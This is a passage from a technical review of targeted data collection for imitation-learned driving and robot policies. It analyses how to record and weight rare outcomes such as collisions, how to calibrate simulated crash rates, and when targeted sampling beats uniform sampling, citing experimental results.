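$$U(\phi)=-\frac{1}{|D_\phi|}\sum_{k\in D_\phi}\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_k}.$$

A positive value means that giving these demonstrations slightly more weight would reduce the error on the target. To calculate the derivative, a program works backward through the training process, which takes 10 to 15 minutes on four graphics processors. The method requests the next batch from the task with the highest value and then recalculates, because a task becomes less useful once the data contains enough of it. Occasionally, the vision-language model uses the rankings of earlier tasks to propose new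 ones.

Dass and colleagues tested this on three target tasks in simulation, with 30 batches of 10 or 20 demonstrations. Final success rates were 68, 70 and 57 percent. Choosing tasks at random gave much worse results than any other method, including dividing the budget equally among tasks from the vision-language model. The full method matched or beat the best alternative on every target.

On a real robot, the full method raised average success over four target tasks by about 25 percent compared with dividing collection equally among the model's suggestions. Each policy had only 20 attempts per task, so the average is more reliable than the results for individual tasks. In a separate test with a fixed collection of 49 tasks, policies trained on data selected by the method did better than those trained on the entire collection, although the entire collection included data from the target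 room.

Much of the benefit came from a sensible initial list of tasks. Eight roboticists planned the collection for the simulated targets with the same information and budget. On average, their plans worked about as well as dividing the budget equally among the tasks the model suggested. Results also depended on the model. When Dass and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, success fell from 70 to 52 percent on one target and rose from 57 to 64 percent on another.

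On two of the three targets, datasets with higher average usefulness estimates tended to produce more successful policies, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.78. On the third, the correlation was −0.23, possibly because all the datasets produced policies with similar success rates.

This method can easily miss a rare outcome because it rates data by the average error on a few target demonstrations. The simulated targets had 3 to 5 demonstrations each, and the real ones had 15 to 50. An outcome that occurs once in 100 episodes has a 61 percent chance of being absent from 50 demonstrations. If no target demonstration contains a hard stop, the method will probably rate recordings of hard stops as useless. A developer who already has a few examples of the outcome could add them to the target demonstrations, and the method could then search for data that helps with them.

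### Starting from uncertain states

Another approach changes where in a task a demonstration begins, but not the environment. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this on ten simulated tasks with π0-FAST, a large pretrained robot policy. A separate program used the probabilities the policy gave to its actions to predict when the policy needed help. The simulator returned to the first state the program flagged in an attempt, and an expert completed the task from there. A comparison set had the same number of demonstrations, all from the usual start. Both sets covered the five tasks on which the policy was weakest. Karli and Fitzgerald retrained the policy separately on each set, along with the original data.

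| Policy | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before new data | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| New demonstrations from the usual start | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| New demonstrations from uncertain states | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Each overall figure comes from 500 attempts, so the difference of 12 points is too large to be due to chance variation among attempts. But it depends heavily on which statistics the policy uses to rescale positions and movements. These statistics come from the training data, and Karli and Fitzgerald recalculated them after adding the new demonstrations. When they kept the original statistics, the policy trained on demonstrations from uncertain states succeeded in 308 of 500 attempts and the comparison policy in 303. They suggest that the old statistics held the policy close to its earlier behavior and kept it from learning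 from the new data.

They also saved several versions of each policy and reported the highest success rate among them, which tends to favor lucky results. A second way of training the help predictor gave a similar advantage, 70.8 percent against 61.6 percent, but this also became statistically insignificant with the old statistics.

Recording a demonstration from every flagged state was no better than recording one from only the first. It gave 68.4 percent, not reliably different from the 72.4 percent for the first state alone, and required more demonstrations. The first flagged state may already be where the attempt starts to go wrong, and a demonstration from there also covers what follows.

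The policy still needed the original data for all ten tasks. When Karli and Fitzgerald trained only on the new demonstrations from uncertain states, overall success fell to 28.4 percent, and the policy succeeded once in 250 attempts on the five tasks those demonstrations covered. One likely reason is that the demonstrations begin partway through a task and show little about how to start it. When the researchers mixed in original data for only those five tasks, success on the other five fell to 83.6 percent.

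These results are more favorable to selecting by uncertainty than those of Prakash and colleagues, whose driving policy became overcautious when they chose states that way. The two measures differ, since Karli and Fitzgerald trained their predictor on examples of robots needing help. However, their method can only start from states the robot has reached, so like other ways of choosing when to ask for help, it wouldn't make cut-ins more frequent.

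### Finding rare driving scenes in recordings

Companies with large fleets can look for rare events in recordings they already have. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of 4,021 short recordings of unusual situations, such as cyclists losing control and animals on the road. Waymo searched its driving logs using automatic rules and a multimodal language model, and human reviewers then removed ordinary scenes.

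In one test, the automatic search reduced 6.39 million miles of driving to 6,888, and the reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, or roughly one mile for every 3,100 driven. Searching recordings is therefore practical for a company that already has millions of miles of them, but not for a developer who has to pay for each demonstration.

Xu and colleagues scored planned paths from 4 to 10 by how closely they followed paths that people rated highly. Training on the new dataset raised a model's score on rare scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. They didn't compare this with training on the same amount of ordinary driving, so the small increase doesn't show how much the selection helped. Bronstein and colleagues' experiment at Waymo, described earlier, is better evidence because it found fewer collisions after training on a tenth of the recordings, with an emphasis on difficult ones. But neither approach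 can supply an event that the fleet has never recorded.

In a simulator, a developer can record more of the rare scenes. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) uses a procedure from two earlier CARLA driving models that divides long routes into short ones with a single scenario each and increases the number of routes with rare scenarios before the expert drives them. This simple form of targeted collection needs no search, but it requires a list of the scenarios that matter.

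### Generating dangerous scenes

Other researchers add a threatening vehicle to an ordinary recording and calculate how the car should respond. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) design the threat for a particular driving planner. They first examined the collisions of one planner, DiffusionDrive, and found that it had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 percent of them. Since the error was usually in the response, they retrained only the part that plans the path.

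Generating realistic video takes about 1.4 hours of graphics-processor time per scene, so using it for every attempt in the search for dangerous scenes would be very slow. Seyam and colleagues instead connect the planner to a small network that reads vehicle positions directly. An optimizer adjusts the other vehicle's steering and acceleration to bring it into the planner's path. For variety, the search keeps the closest encounter for each of 25 combinations of timing and angle of approach, then selects one scene per recording.

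A geometric program then calculates a safe escape, which serves as the demonstration. The program rejects a scene if no escape keeps the car at least 4 meters from the other vehicle after a one-second reaction time, which removed 15 percent of the scenes. Only the final 50 scenes for each planner became video. Training repeated them eight times and mixed them with ordinary driving, so they made up about 14 percent of the examples.

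Seyam and colleagues compared these scenes with three other kinds of generated data, using 50 scenes of each. The table shows collision rates in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that tests planners with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. The results after training are averages over three runs.

| Added training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from small errors in the car's own path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
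| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Close passes not aimed at a planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Threats aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training DiffusionDrive on scenes with threats aimed at the planner reduced its collision rate by 15 percentage points more than training on scenes with scripted vehicles. Part of that difference comes from the demonstrations, because the two sets of scenes used different methods to calculate the correct response. When the scripted scenes used the same geometric escapes as the targeted ones, the collision rate was 30.8 percent. The escapes therefore account for roughly 3 or 4 of the 15 points, and the choice of scenes accounts for the rest.

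Scenes designed for one planner also helped the other, but less. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell only to 30.8 percent when it trained on scenes designed for SparseDrive, while SparseDrive's fell to 15.7 percent when it trained on those designed for DiffusionDrive. Data collected to target one policy's weaknesses may therefore be less useful if the developer switches to another policy.

This experiment has no policy trained on 50 additional ordinary recordings, so it shows that the type of generated scene matters but not how much better generated scenes are than uniform data. The demonstrations are also unsuitable for modeling the student driver, because they show a calculated safe response instead of what the student would do, and because the rejected scenes include those in which a crash may be unavoidable.

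Two further studies suggest that the benefit varies widely. *CriticalScenes* (2026) created 979 usable threats from 53 ordinary recordings and calculated safe responses to them. Training on this kind of data reduced SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7 to 28.2 percent, but the improvement differed between planners. Although Seyam and colleagues also used NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive started at 28.0 percent in their experiment, so the two studies' final rates are not comparable.

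*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) found a much smaller effect. It generated 1,121 dangerous scenarios from formal descriptions drafted by language models and added them to a planner's original training data. The planner's failure rate fell from 36.8 to 34.0 percent on new scenarios from the same generator, and by only 1.9 percentage points on scenarios from a different one. The number of generated scenarios is a poor guide to their value, but these studies differ in too many ways to explain why their results differ. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers still have no standard way to measure how well generated data covers rare events or how much it improves safety when a model drives.

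## Are rare outcomes then produced at the right rate?

An imitator can reproduce most of an expert's collisions and still collide far too often, because match rates don't count collisions that only the imitator has. In the left-turn experiment of Shah and colleagues, the imitator trained with SGDA failed to match about 34 of the 191 episodes that the autopilot crossed without incident. Anywhere from none to all of those 34 could be collisions.

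When the expert's accidents are rare, a few such errors can outnumber them. If the student driver collides once in 500 episodes, and an imitator misses all of these collisions but wrongly collides in 1 percent of the other episodes, the earlier formula for outcome frequency, $q=pm+(1-p)f$, implies that the imitator collides about five times as often as the student.

### Imitated traffic crashes too often

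*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that measures $f$ almost directly. A model controlled one car in a recorded street scene while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. The human who originally drove that car almost always got through safely, so nearly every collision the model had was one the human avoided. The imitation model was SMART, which predicts each road user's next short movement.

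With 10 minutes of human driving as training data, SMART caused a collision in 25 percent of scenes. The rate fell to 12.5 percent with 30 minutes, 6.9 percent with 3 hours, 3.3 percent with 30 hours and 1.6 percent with 52 days. The last step used about 40 times as much data but only halved the rate. A scene lasts nine seconds, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers 0.075 miles in that time. Human drivers usually average about one crash per million miles, so 1.6 percent per scene is about 200,000 times too high. The recorded scenes are busier than average driving, but that can't account for much of the gap.

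Some of the excess may come from the test itself, because recorded cars can't brake for a car that leaves its original path. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured collisions among all moving road users in simulated scenes. GUMP and SMART learn by imitation alone, while CAT-K and R1Sim add training on the model's own driving. CRAFT, the paper's own method, steers a trained model away from actions that a second network rates as unreasonable.

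| Traffic | Road users that collide | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.56% | 5.2% |
| GUMP | 4.06% | 36.3% |
| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% |
| CAT-K | 3.41% | 15.7% |
| R1Sim | 3.36% | 15.5% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 2.46% | 10.8% |

Most of the recorded "collisions" are presumably overlaps between imprecise vehicle outlines, since real crashes don't happen in 5 percent of nine-second scenes. Even compared with this inflated baseline, the four existing models have 6 to 7 times as many colliding road users, and CRAFT has more than 4 times as many.

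*Adversarial imitation* addresses the cause more directly. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish recorded driving from the policy's driving, and the policy learns to produce driving that the critic can't distinguish from the recordings. The policy drives in a simulator during training, so it also learns from the states that its own errors lead to. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) tested this with 45 minutes of traffic from a Los Angeles highway. The adversarially trained policies collided and left the road less often than behavior-cloned policies of similar design. The best of them matched the human data more closely than the cloned policies did on everything except hard braking, which it did too seldom because it rarely took extreme actions. The same policy can therefore be reasonably accurate on one rare outcome and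 produce too little of another.

Adding a penalty for collisions, hard braking and leaving the road reduced all three further. *Apollo World* (2026) reports a similar effect from reinforcement learning, which cut simulated road users' collision rate from 1.51 to 0.60 percent. Their average distance from the recorded paths rose from 0.74 to 0.78 meters. But a penalty contains no information about how often people crash, so it lowers the crash rate whether that rate started above or below the human one. A developer who wants realistic accident rates has to know when to stop lowering them.

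### What the Waymo benchmark can detect

The standard test of simulated traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, an entrant receives one second of a recorded scene and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark then uses those simulations to estimate how probable the real continuation was, based on features such as speed, distance to other road users and whether a collision occurred. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain that they didn't simply count collisions, since a simulator in which nobody moves would have none.

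*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists the leading results under the 2025 scoring rules. SMART-R1 scored 0.7855 and TrajTok scored 0.7852. The recorded future scored 0.8330, and a model in which everyone keeps a constant velocity scored 0.3985. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

These scores give little information about crash frequency. Suppose a recorded car did not collide, but it collides in 2 of the 32 simulated futures. The recorded outcome has a likelihood of about 30/32, or 94 percent, while a simulator without any collisions would get about 100 percent. The score can therefore penalize too many collisions, but it can penalize too few only in scenes where the recording contains one. The 44,920 test scenes total about 100 hours. At 30 miles per hour and one crash per million miles, ten cars driving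 for that long would have about 0.03 crashes in total.

When Wang and colleagues applied CRAFT to CAT-K, collisions fell but the realism score dropped from 0.765 to 0.719. They argue that the score favors copying recorded behavior even where it makes no sense in the simulated scene. The score may also have dropped because the benchmark rewards a realistic spread of futures, and CRAFT seems to have made the futures much more alike. In their results before CRAFT, a simulated path was on average 3.88 meters from the recorded one, and the closest was 1.99 meters away. Afterward, the average was 3.55 meters and the closest was 3.34 meters, so the best future was hardly better than the average one.

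### Tuning simulated crashes to the real rate

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) compared simulated crashes with real ones at one busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the traffic, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 provided the types and severity of crashes. Their simulator, NeuralNDE, includes an imitation model, trained partly with an adversarial critic, that predicts the movements of all vehicles together. On its own, this model can produce crashes at an unrealistically high rate, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of dangerous situations in the training data.

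They correct this while the simulation runs. Whenever the model's next step would cause a crash, the simulator lets it happen with a certain *acceptance probability*. Otherwise, a second network, trained on simple physical rules, changes the vehicles' movements to prevent it. To find the right probability, Yan and colleagues start from a guess $p_i$, measure the resulting crash rate $c_i$ and update the guess using the real rate $c^{\text{real}}$:

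$$p_{i+1}=p_i\,\frac{c^{\text{real}}}{c_i}.$$

If accepting 10 percent of crashes gave 4 crashes per 10,000 kilometers and the real rate were 1.2, the next guess for the acceptance probability would be 3 percent. A second adjustment corrects the mix of crash types. If rear-end crashes made up 25 percent of simulated crashes but 50 percent of real ones, their acceptance probability would double to 6 percent.

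After calibration, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers over about 15,000 simulated hours, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. This shows that the calibration worked, but it is not an independent test, because the calibration targets this rate. The match in crash types is not an independent test either, for the same reason. Better evidence comes from quantities that Yan and colleagues did not tune, such as crash severity and the distances between vehicles in near misses, which also resembled the real data.

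The right rate also depends on the place. The roundabout's crash rate is nearly 200 times the general average of one crash per million miles, so a simulator calibrated to the average would produce far too few crashes there.

This method has a drawback for modeling an individual driver: the acceptance probability is the same for all crashes of one type, so it removes correct collisions along with false ones. Suppose a student collides under 1 percent of conditions, and an imitator collides under 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, for a total collision frequency of 5.75 percent. Accepting 17.4 percent of the imitator's collisions lowers that frequency to 1 percent, but it also lowers the match rate on the student's collisions from 80 to 14 percent.

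The filter also can't create a kind of crash that the imitator never produces, whatever the acceptance probability. Targeted collection and calibration could therefore complement each other, with new demonstrations supplying the missing kinds of crash and the filter setting how often they occur. But calibration needs a known crash rate, and a developer with a few hundred recordings of one student may not have a reliable estimate of it.

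### Later attempts to get the rate right

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, object to correcting crash rates after the fact and look for a driver model that needs no correction. Their network predicts the mean and standard deviation of a car's next acceleration, and the simulator then draws the actual acceleration at random. Most such models draw from a Gaussian distribution, in which extreme values are extraordinarily rare. Chen and colleagues instead use a distribution where the probability of a deviation larger than $\sigma$ predicted standard deviations is

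$$\delta(\sigma)=\left(1+\frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^{1/k},\qquad a>0,\;k<0,$$

which falls much more slowly.

The Gaussian model had no crashes in 35.3 million simulated highway miles, although at the real rate of about 2 per million miles it would have had around 70. The new model had 3.1 per million, which did not differ significantly from the real rate. This is weak evidence that the rates match, because the reported test statistic implies only about four crashes in 1.3 million miles. With so few crashes, the model's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than half to four times the real one.

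Chen and colleagues also suggest that an earlier simulator, apparently NeuralNDE, needed a correction because it underestimated extremes. But NeuralNDE's correction removes crashes, because the uncorrected model produced too many. Both simulators used Gaussian distributions and erred in opposite directions, so the shape of the distribution can't be the whole explanation.

Other work since 2023 has made simulated crashes easier to control or more lifelike. *RADE* lets the user choose a risk level, and the share of episodes with a crash rose from 20.6 to 50.6 percent as the requested risk increased. This is useful for producing dangerous traffic on demand, but even the lowest figure is far above the crash rate on any real road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) concentrates on the moments before impact, including when drivers respond to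 a risk and how they brake, which a simulator could get wrong even if it produced the right number of crashes.

### What targeted collection does to frequencies

If a developer records more episodes with cut-ins, does the imitator learn to expect cut-ins everywhere? It depends on whether the policy observes everything that the expert responds to. Let $o$ be the policy's observation, $h$ anything else that affects the expert, and $\pi^*$ the expert's own rule. With enough data, a flexible imitator learns the probability of each action $a$ in the collected data:

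$$P_{\text{col}}(a\mid o)=\sum_h \pi^*(a\mid o,h)\,P_{\text{col}}(h\mid o).$$

Choosing different conditions changes only the last factor. If nothing is hidden, that factor disappears and the imitator learns $\pi^*(a\mid o)$, whichever conditions the developer chose. An imitator that brakes only when a car cuts in follows the same rule whether cut-ins make up 1 or 50 percent of the recordings. In ordinary traffic, it will brake for cut-ins as often as they occur there. However, a policy too simple to fit the whole rule can still shift toward the situations most common in the recordings.

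The result is different when something is hidden. Suppose a hazard that the policy can't detect is present in 1 percent of natural episodes but 30 percent of the collected ones, and the expert brakes only when it is present. To the policy, all these episodes look the same. It learns that the expert brakes 30 percent of the time, so in natural traffic it brakes in 30 percent of episodes instead of 1 percent. (A policy that averages actions would instead brake at 30 percent of the expert's pressure every time.)

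Giving each episode its importance weight corrects this, because here the weights undo the emphasis on rare cases. Episodes with the hazard get a weight of $0.01/0.30=0.033$, and those without it get $0.99/0.70=1.414$. The weighted share of braking is then $0.30\times0.033$, or 1 percent.

| In natural episodes | Hidden hazard, no weights | Hidden hazard, weighted | Visible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
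| Imitator brakes | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Imitator brakes when the hazard is present | 30% | 1% | 100% |
| Imitator does the same as the expert | 69.6% | 98.0% | 100% |

The weights correct the frequency, but they lower the match rate on the hazard from 30 to 1 percent. This loses little of value, because the uncorrected imitator was braking at random. Only a policy that can detect the hazard gets both the frequency and the match rate right.

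This problem is common in driving data. Wang and colleagues describe a car that brakes for an obstacle its sensors can't see. An imitator trained on that recording may learn to stop for no reason. In the SGDA experiment, the imitator received information about the second car only when that car was in view. If the expert could react before then, SGDA's larger share of dangerous approaches could have made the imitator too cautious on an apparently empty road. That might contribute to its lower match rate on ordinary crossings in the turns, although having fewer ordinary demonstrations could also explain it.

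Selecting recordings after the expert has driven can cause the same bias even when nothing in the scene is hidden. If a student brakes at random in 1 percent of identical situations, and a developer keeps every episode with braking but only one in 42 of the others, braking again makes up about 30 percent of the data. SGDA avoids this bias by choosing conditions before the expert drives. The robot trial did not avoid it, because it kept only successful episodes.

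### The cost of the correction

Like other unequal weights, these reduce the effective sample size. If the natural shares of the different kinds of episode are $p_i$ and the collected shares are $r_i$, then for $N$ episodes it is about

$$\frac{N}{\sum_i p_i^2/r_i}.$$

With 1,000 episodes, 30 percent of which contain the hazard, the effective sample size is 714. The loss is modest because 700 ordinary episodes remain. If 90 percent of the episodes contained the hazard, the effective size would be 102, and at 99 percent it would be 10. Ten ordinary episodes, each with a weight of 99, would then determine almost everything the imitator learns about normal driving, and one unusual episode could distort it badly. Keeping a substantial share of uniformly drawn episodes limits this variance.

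Weighting also returns the hazard to 1 percent of the training loss, which revives the problem that a small share is slow to learn. The developer does keep the variety of 300 recorded hazards, where 1,000 natural episodes would contain about 10. Another option is to train without weights and correct the policy's probabilities afterward. In the example, this means multiplying the odds of braking by

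$$\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.30/0.70}=0.0236.$$

The correction turns a predicted probability of 30 percent into 1 percent. If a visible clue had raised the prediction to 80 percent, the corrected probability would be 8.6 percent. The correction is simple here because the expert brakes exactly when the hazard is present, but in general it is more complicated.

Both methods require the developer to know how common each condition is in the setting of interest and in the collected data. A simulator records which hazards it created, even if the policy can't observe them. But SGDA picks conditions through an optimizer and a selection step, so the developer would have to estimate their probabilities from counts, which are unreliable for rare conditions. Uniform sampling doesn't guarantee natural frequencies either. For example, drawing a second car's speed evenly from its allowed range doesn't show how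 often such a car appears on a real road.

Estimating the accident rate of a finished policy is easier than training one. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* tested two automated drivers in traffic made deliberately more dangerous than normal. It estimated their accident rates as accurately as tests in natural traffic did, with orders of magnitude less simulation. A developer could also use dangerous conditions to check how often an imitation policy collides, provided the results are weighted to reflect how often those conditions occur in natural traffic.

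### Hazards that the expert expects

Staging hazards may also change how the expert drives. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the human drove through the same simulated intersection repeatedly. A driver in that position may soon learn to watch for the car that ignores the traffic laws, and would then brake earlier than on an ordinary road. The absence of physical danger could instead encourage the driver to take risks. Shah and colleagues did not measure either effect, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

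The weights above can't correct this, because they assume that the student reacts to a given hazard in the same way however often hazards occur. If the student has become more alert, every episode in the session is affected, including the uneventful ones, and no recording shows how the student reacts when unprepared. A developer could check for this by comparing each student's response to the first cut-in, after a long uneventful stretch, with their responses to later ones. But each student has only one first cut-in, so the most natural reactions are the slowest to collect.

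## When should targeted sampling beat uniform sampling?

Targeted collection uses simulated runs so that it needs fewer expert episodes, and it records fewer ordinary episodes so that it can record more rare ones. Simple arithmetic shows when each trade-off is worthwhile. Research on *active learning*, in which a program chooses which examples people label, can be used to test this arithmetic on much larger datasets than those in the driving experiments.

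### The cost of finding rare examples

Suppose the student driver collides in a share $p$ of episodes under uniformly drawn conditions and in a share $q$ under conditions chosen by a search. Recording $k$ collisions then takes an average of $k/p$ student episodes with uniform sampling and $k/q$ with targeted sampling. With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.3$, recording 20 collisions takes an average of 2,000 episodes with uniform sampling and 67 with targeted sampling. If an episode lasts one minute, the student drives for about 33 hours with uniform sampling and a little over an hour with targeted sampling. The uniform total is also harder to plan for because its standard deviation is 445 episodes, compared with 12 for the targeted total.

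The search has its own cost. Let a student episode cost $C$, let a simulated run cost $c$, and let the search use $m$ runs for each condition it chooses. Targeted collection is then cheaper if

$$\frac{k}{q}(C+mc)<\frac{k}{p}\,C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{c}{C}<\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right).$$

Shah and colleagues ran 200 simulations for every 100 conditions they chose, so $m=2$ and the limit is 14.5. The search is therefore worthwhile as long as one simulated run costs less than 14.5 of the student's episodes. Simulated runs normally cost far less than a person's time, so computing costs would rarely rule out a search that works this well.

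The larger risk is that the search finds conditions that rarely produce collisions. If they do so 1.2 percent of the time instead of 30, targeted sampling beats uniform sampling only if a simulated run uses less than a tenth of the resources of a student episode. Below 1 percent, targeted sampling is worse even if simulation uses no resources.

A poor imitator can also make $m$ very large. Suppose the search runs the imitator under random conditions and keeps the conditions where it collides. If the imitator collides in a share $r$ of runs, each chosen condition takes $1/r$ runs, and the limit on $c/C$ becomes $r(q/p-1)$. With $r=0.005$, a simulated run has to cost less than about a seventh of a student episode. With $r=0$, the search never ends unless near misses also count, as SGDA's graded scores allow.

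The saving also depends on how concentrated the outcome is. For the nut-task policy in *Mulligan*, even a perfect search for the hardest quarter of starting states would cut the episodes needed to see a given number of failures by about 74 percent, compared with 97 percent in the collision example.

A developer can check $q$ after one round. Suppose 200 uniform demonstrations contain no collisions and the first 100 targeted ones contain five. If the search had no effect, all five would fall among the targeted episodes about 0.4 percent of the time. A single collision among the 100 would be weak evidence, because it would fall there by chance a third of the time.

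### How many examples of each outcome to record

The 2,000 uniform episodes and the 67 targeted episodes each include 20 in which the student collides. However, the uniform set has 1,980 episodes without a collision, and the targeted set has only 47. An imitator also has to learn from ordinary driving, so the developer has to decide how to divide a fixed number of demonstrations between uniform and targeted sampling.

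Suppose the imitator's error on outcome $i$ is $a_i/n_i$ after $n_i$ examples, where a larger $a_i$ means that the outcome is harder to learn. If outcome $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the final score, the total error is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i a_i}{n_i},\qquad \sum_i n_i=N.$$

One more example of outcome $i$ reduces this total by about $w_i a_i/n_i^2$. At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every outcome, because otherwise the developer could lower the total by swapping an example of one outcome for one of another. The best $n_i$ is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{w_i a_i}$.

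In this example, two outcomes make up 99 and 1 percent of episodes and are equally hard to learn ($a_i=1$). The table gives the total error when each outcome is weighted by its frequency, and when each rare episode counts 100 times as much as a common one.

| Share of rare examples in the data | Error, weighted by frequency | Error, rare episodes count 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform) | 2.0/N | 101/N |
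| 9.1% | 1.2/N | 12/N |
| 30% | 1.4/N | 4.7/N |
| 50% (half and half) | 2.0/N | 4.0/N |

When each outcome's error is weighted by how often the outcome occurs, uniform sampling and an even split between rare and common outcomes do equally well, and any share of rare examples between those two does better. The best share is 9.1 percent, or about 37 of 400 demonstrations, compared with 4 under uniform sampling. This reduces the error on the rare outcome from 0.25 to 0.027 and raises the error on the common one only from 0.0025 to 0.0028.

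When rare episodes count 100 times as much as ordinary ones, splitting demonstrations evenly between the two is almost exactly the best choice. Uniform sampling would need about 25 times as many demonstrations to do as well. A developer therefore has to decide how much a missed collision matters before choosing a sampling method.

These figures illustrate the principle and do not predict experimental results. They assume that both outcomes follow the same learning curve, that examples of one teach nothing about the other, and that the developer can record whichever outcome is wanted. A search with $q=0.3$ violates the last assumption, because rare examples can make up only 30 percent of the data even if every condition is targeted. When rare episodes count 100 times as much, this limit raises the lowest possible error from 4.0/N to 4.7/N, still far below uniform sampling's 101/N. If outcomes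 are weighted by frequency instead, the developer would target about 28 percent of the episodes and draw the rest uniformly.

### When extra examples help less

The square-root rule depends on error falling in proportion to $1/n$. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derive a more general rule for groups in a training set. If error for group $i$ falls as $a_i/n_i^s$, the best $n_i$ is proportional to $(w_ia_i)^{1/(s+1)}$, which is the square-root rule when $s=1$. They trace the idea of choosing each group's share of the data to Neyman's 1934 work on surveys.

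They estimated $s$ for two groups in each of five datasets, including skin-lesion images, book reviews and census records. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.54, and eight of the ten were below 0.25. When $s$ is that low, adding examples of a group reduces its error slowly, and the best share of examples for each group is close to its natural share.

With $s=0.5$, the best share for the 1 percent outcome falls from 9.1 to 4.5 percent. The average error at that share is 3 percent lower than with uniform sampling, instead of 40 percent lower, and half-and-half collection gives an error 29 percent higher than uniform sampling. If rare episodes count 100 times as much, half-and-half collection still reduces the error by a factor of about 4, compared with 25 at $s=1$. None of the five datasets involved imitation policies, so the right exponent for driving could be different, but assuming $s=1$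 probably overstates the benefit of targeted collection.

Rolf and colleagues also include an error term that depends only on the total number of examples. In driving, ordinary crossings may teach an imitator to steer and judge distances, skills it also needs before a collision. Changing the mix of outcomes doesn't affect this term, so the percentage gain from targeting is smaller than a calculation that treats each outcome separately suggests.

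The best shares are difficult to estimate from a small sample. In a test with reviews of history and fantasy books, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre to choose the mix for a new dataset. They aimed to minimize the error on whichever genre the model predicted worse. Across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a dataset of 40,000 reviews varied from almost zero to 82 percent. A developer with a handful of recorded collisions would have much less data.

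Under this rule, the most useful example is the one that reduces the weighted error most, so the outcome with the largest error is not always the best target. If a student's collisions are partly random, the imitator's match rate on them will stay low however many collisions the developer records. SGDA would keep giving these collisions a high weight, because it bases its selection weights on the current mismatch.

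Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction on robot arms in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*. They varied factors such as lighting, camera position and table height. For each pair of factors, they trained policies on different amounts of the existing data and fitted a curve to the success rates. They then collected all their new demonstrations for the pair with the greatest predicted improvement.

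The table shows average success on five simulated tasks.

| How to spend the budget | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest predicted improvement | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Factor with the lowest success | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equally among all factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |

Collecting demonstrations for the factor with the lowest success rate was better on average than dividing them equally among the factors, but it was unreliable. When the task was pulling a cube with a tool and both the scene's appearance and layout changed, 100 new demonstrations chosen this way led to a 62.5 percent success rate, compared with 78.5 percent for the equal division. Choosing by predicted improvement did at least as well as the equal division on every task at both budgets, though in one case it led by only 0.1 points.

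### A test with one match in 300,000

In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a much rarer outcome than any in the driving experiments. The task was to find pairs of questions on the website Quora with the same meaning. The training pool had 38 billion pairs, and about one in 300,000 was a match. Each method could request labels for 232,100 pairs, except the one that used the original dataset.

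*Uncertainty sampling* requests labels for the pairs the current model is least certain about, retrains the model, and repeats. *Adaptive retrieval* does the same with the pairs most likely to match. Mussmann and colleagues compared these methods with random selection and with a one-time selection of the pairs that were most similar according to a language model trained without labels for this task. They measured *average precision*, which is high when a model ranks true matches above other pairs.

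| Training data | Matches in the data | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 | 2.8% |
| Most similar pairs, chosen once | 16,422 | 25.1% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 32.5% |
| Adaptive retrieval | 103,181 | 32.4% |
| Original Quora dataset | 124,625 | 15.4% |

The calculation fits these counts well. At a rate of one in 300,000, random selection should have found 0.8 matches, and it found one. Uncertainty sampling had a success rate of 38 percent, close to the 30 percent in the collision example, but here $q/p$ is more than 100,000, so random selection could not have found as many matches with any realistic number of labels.

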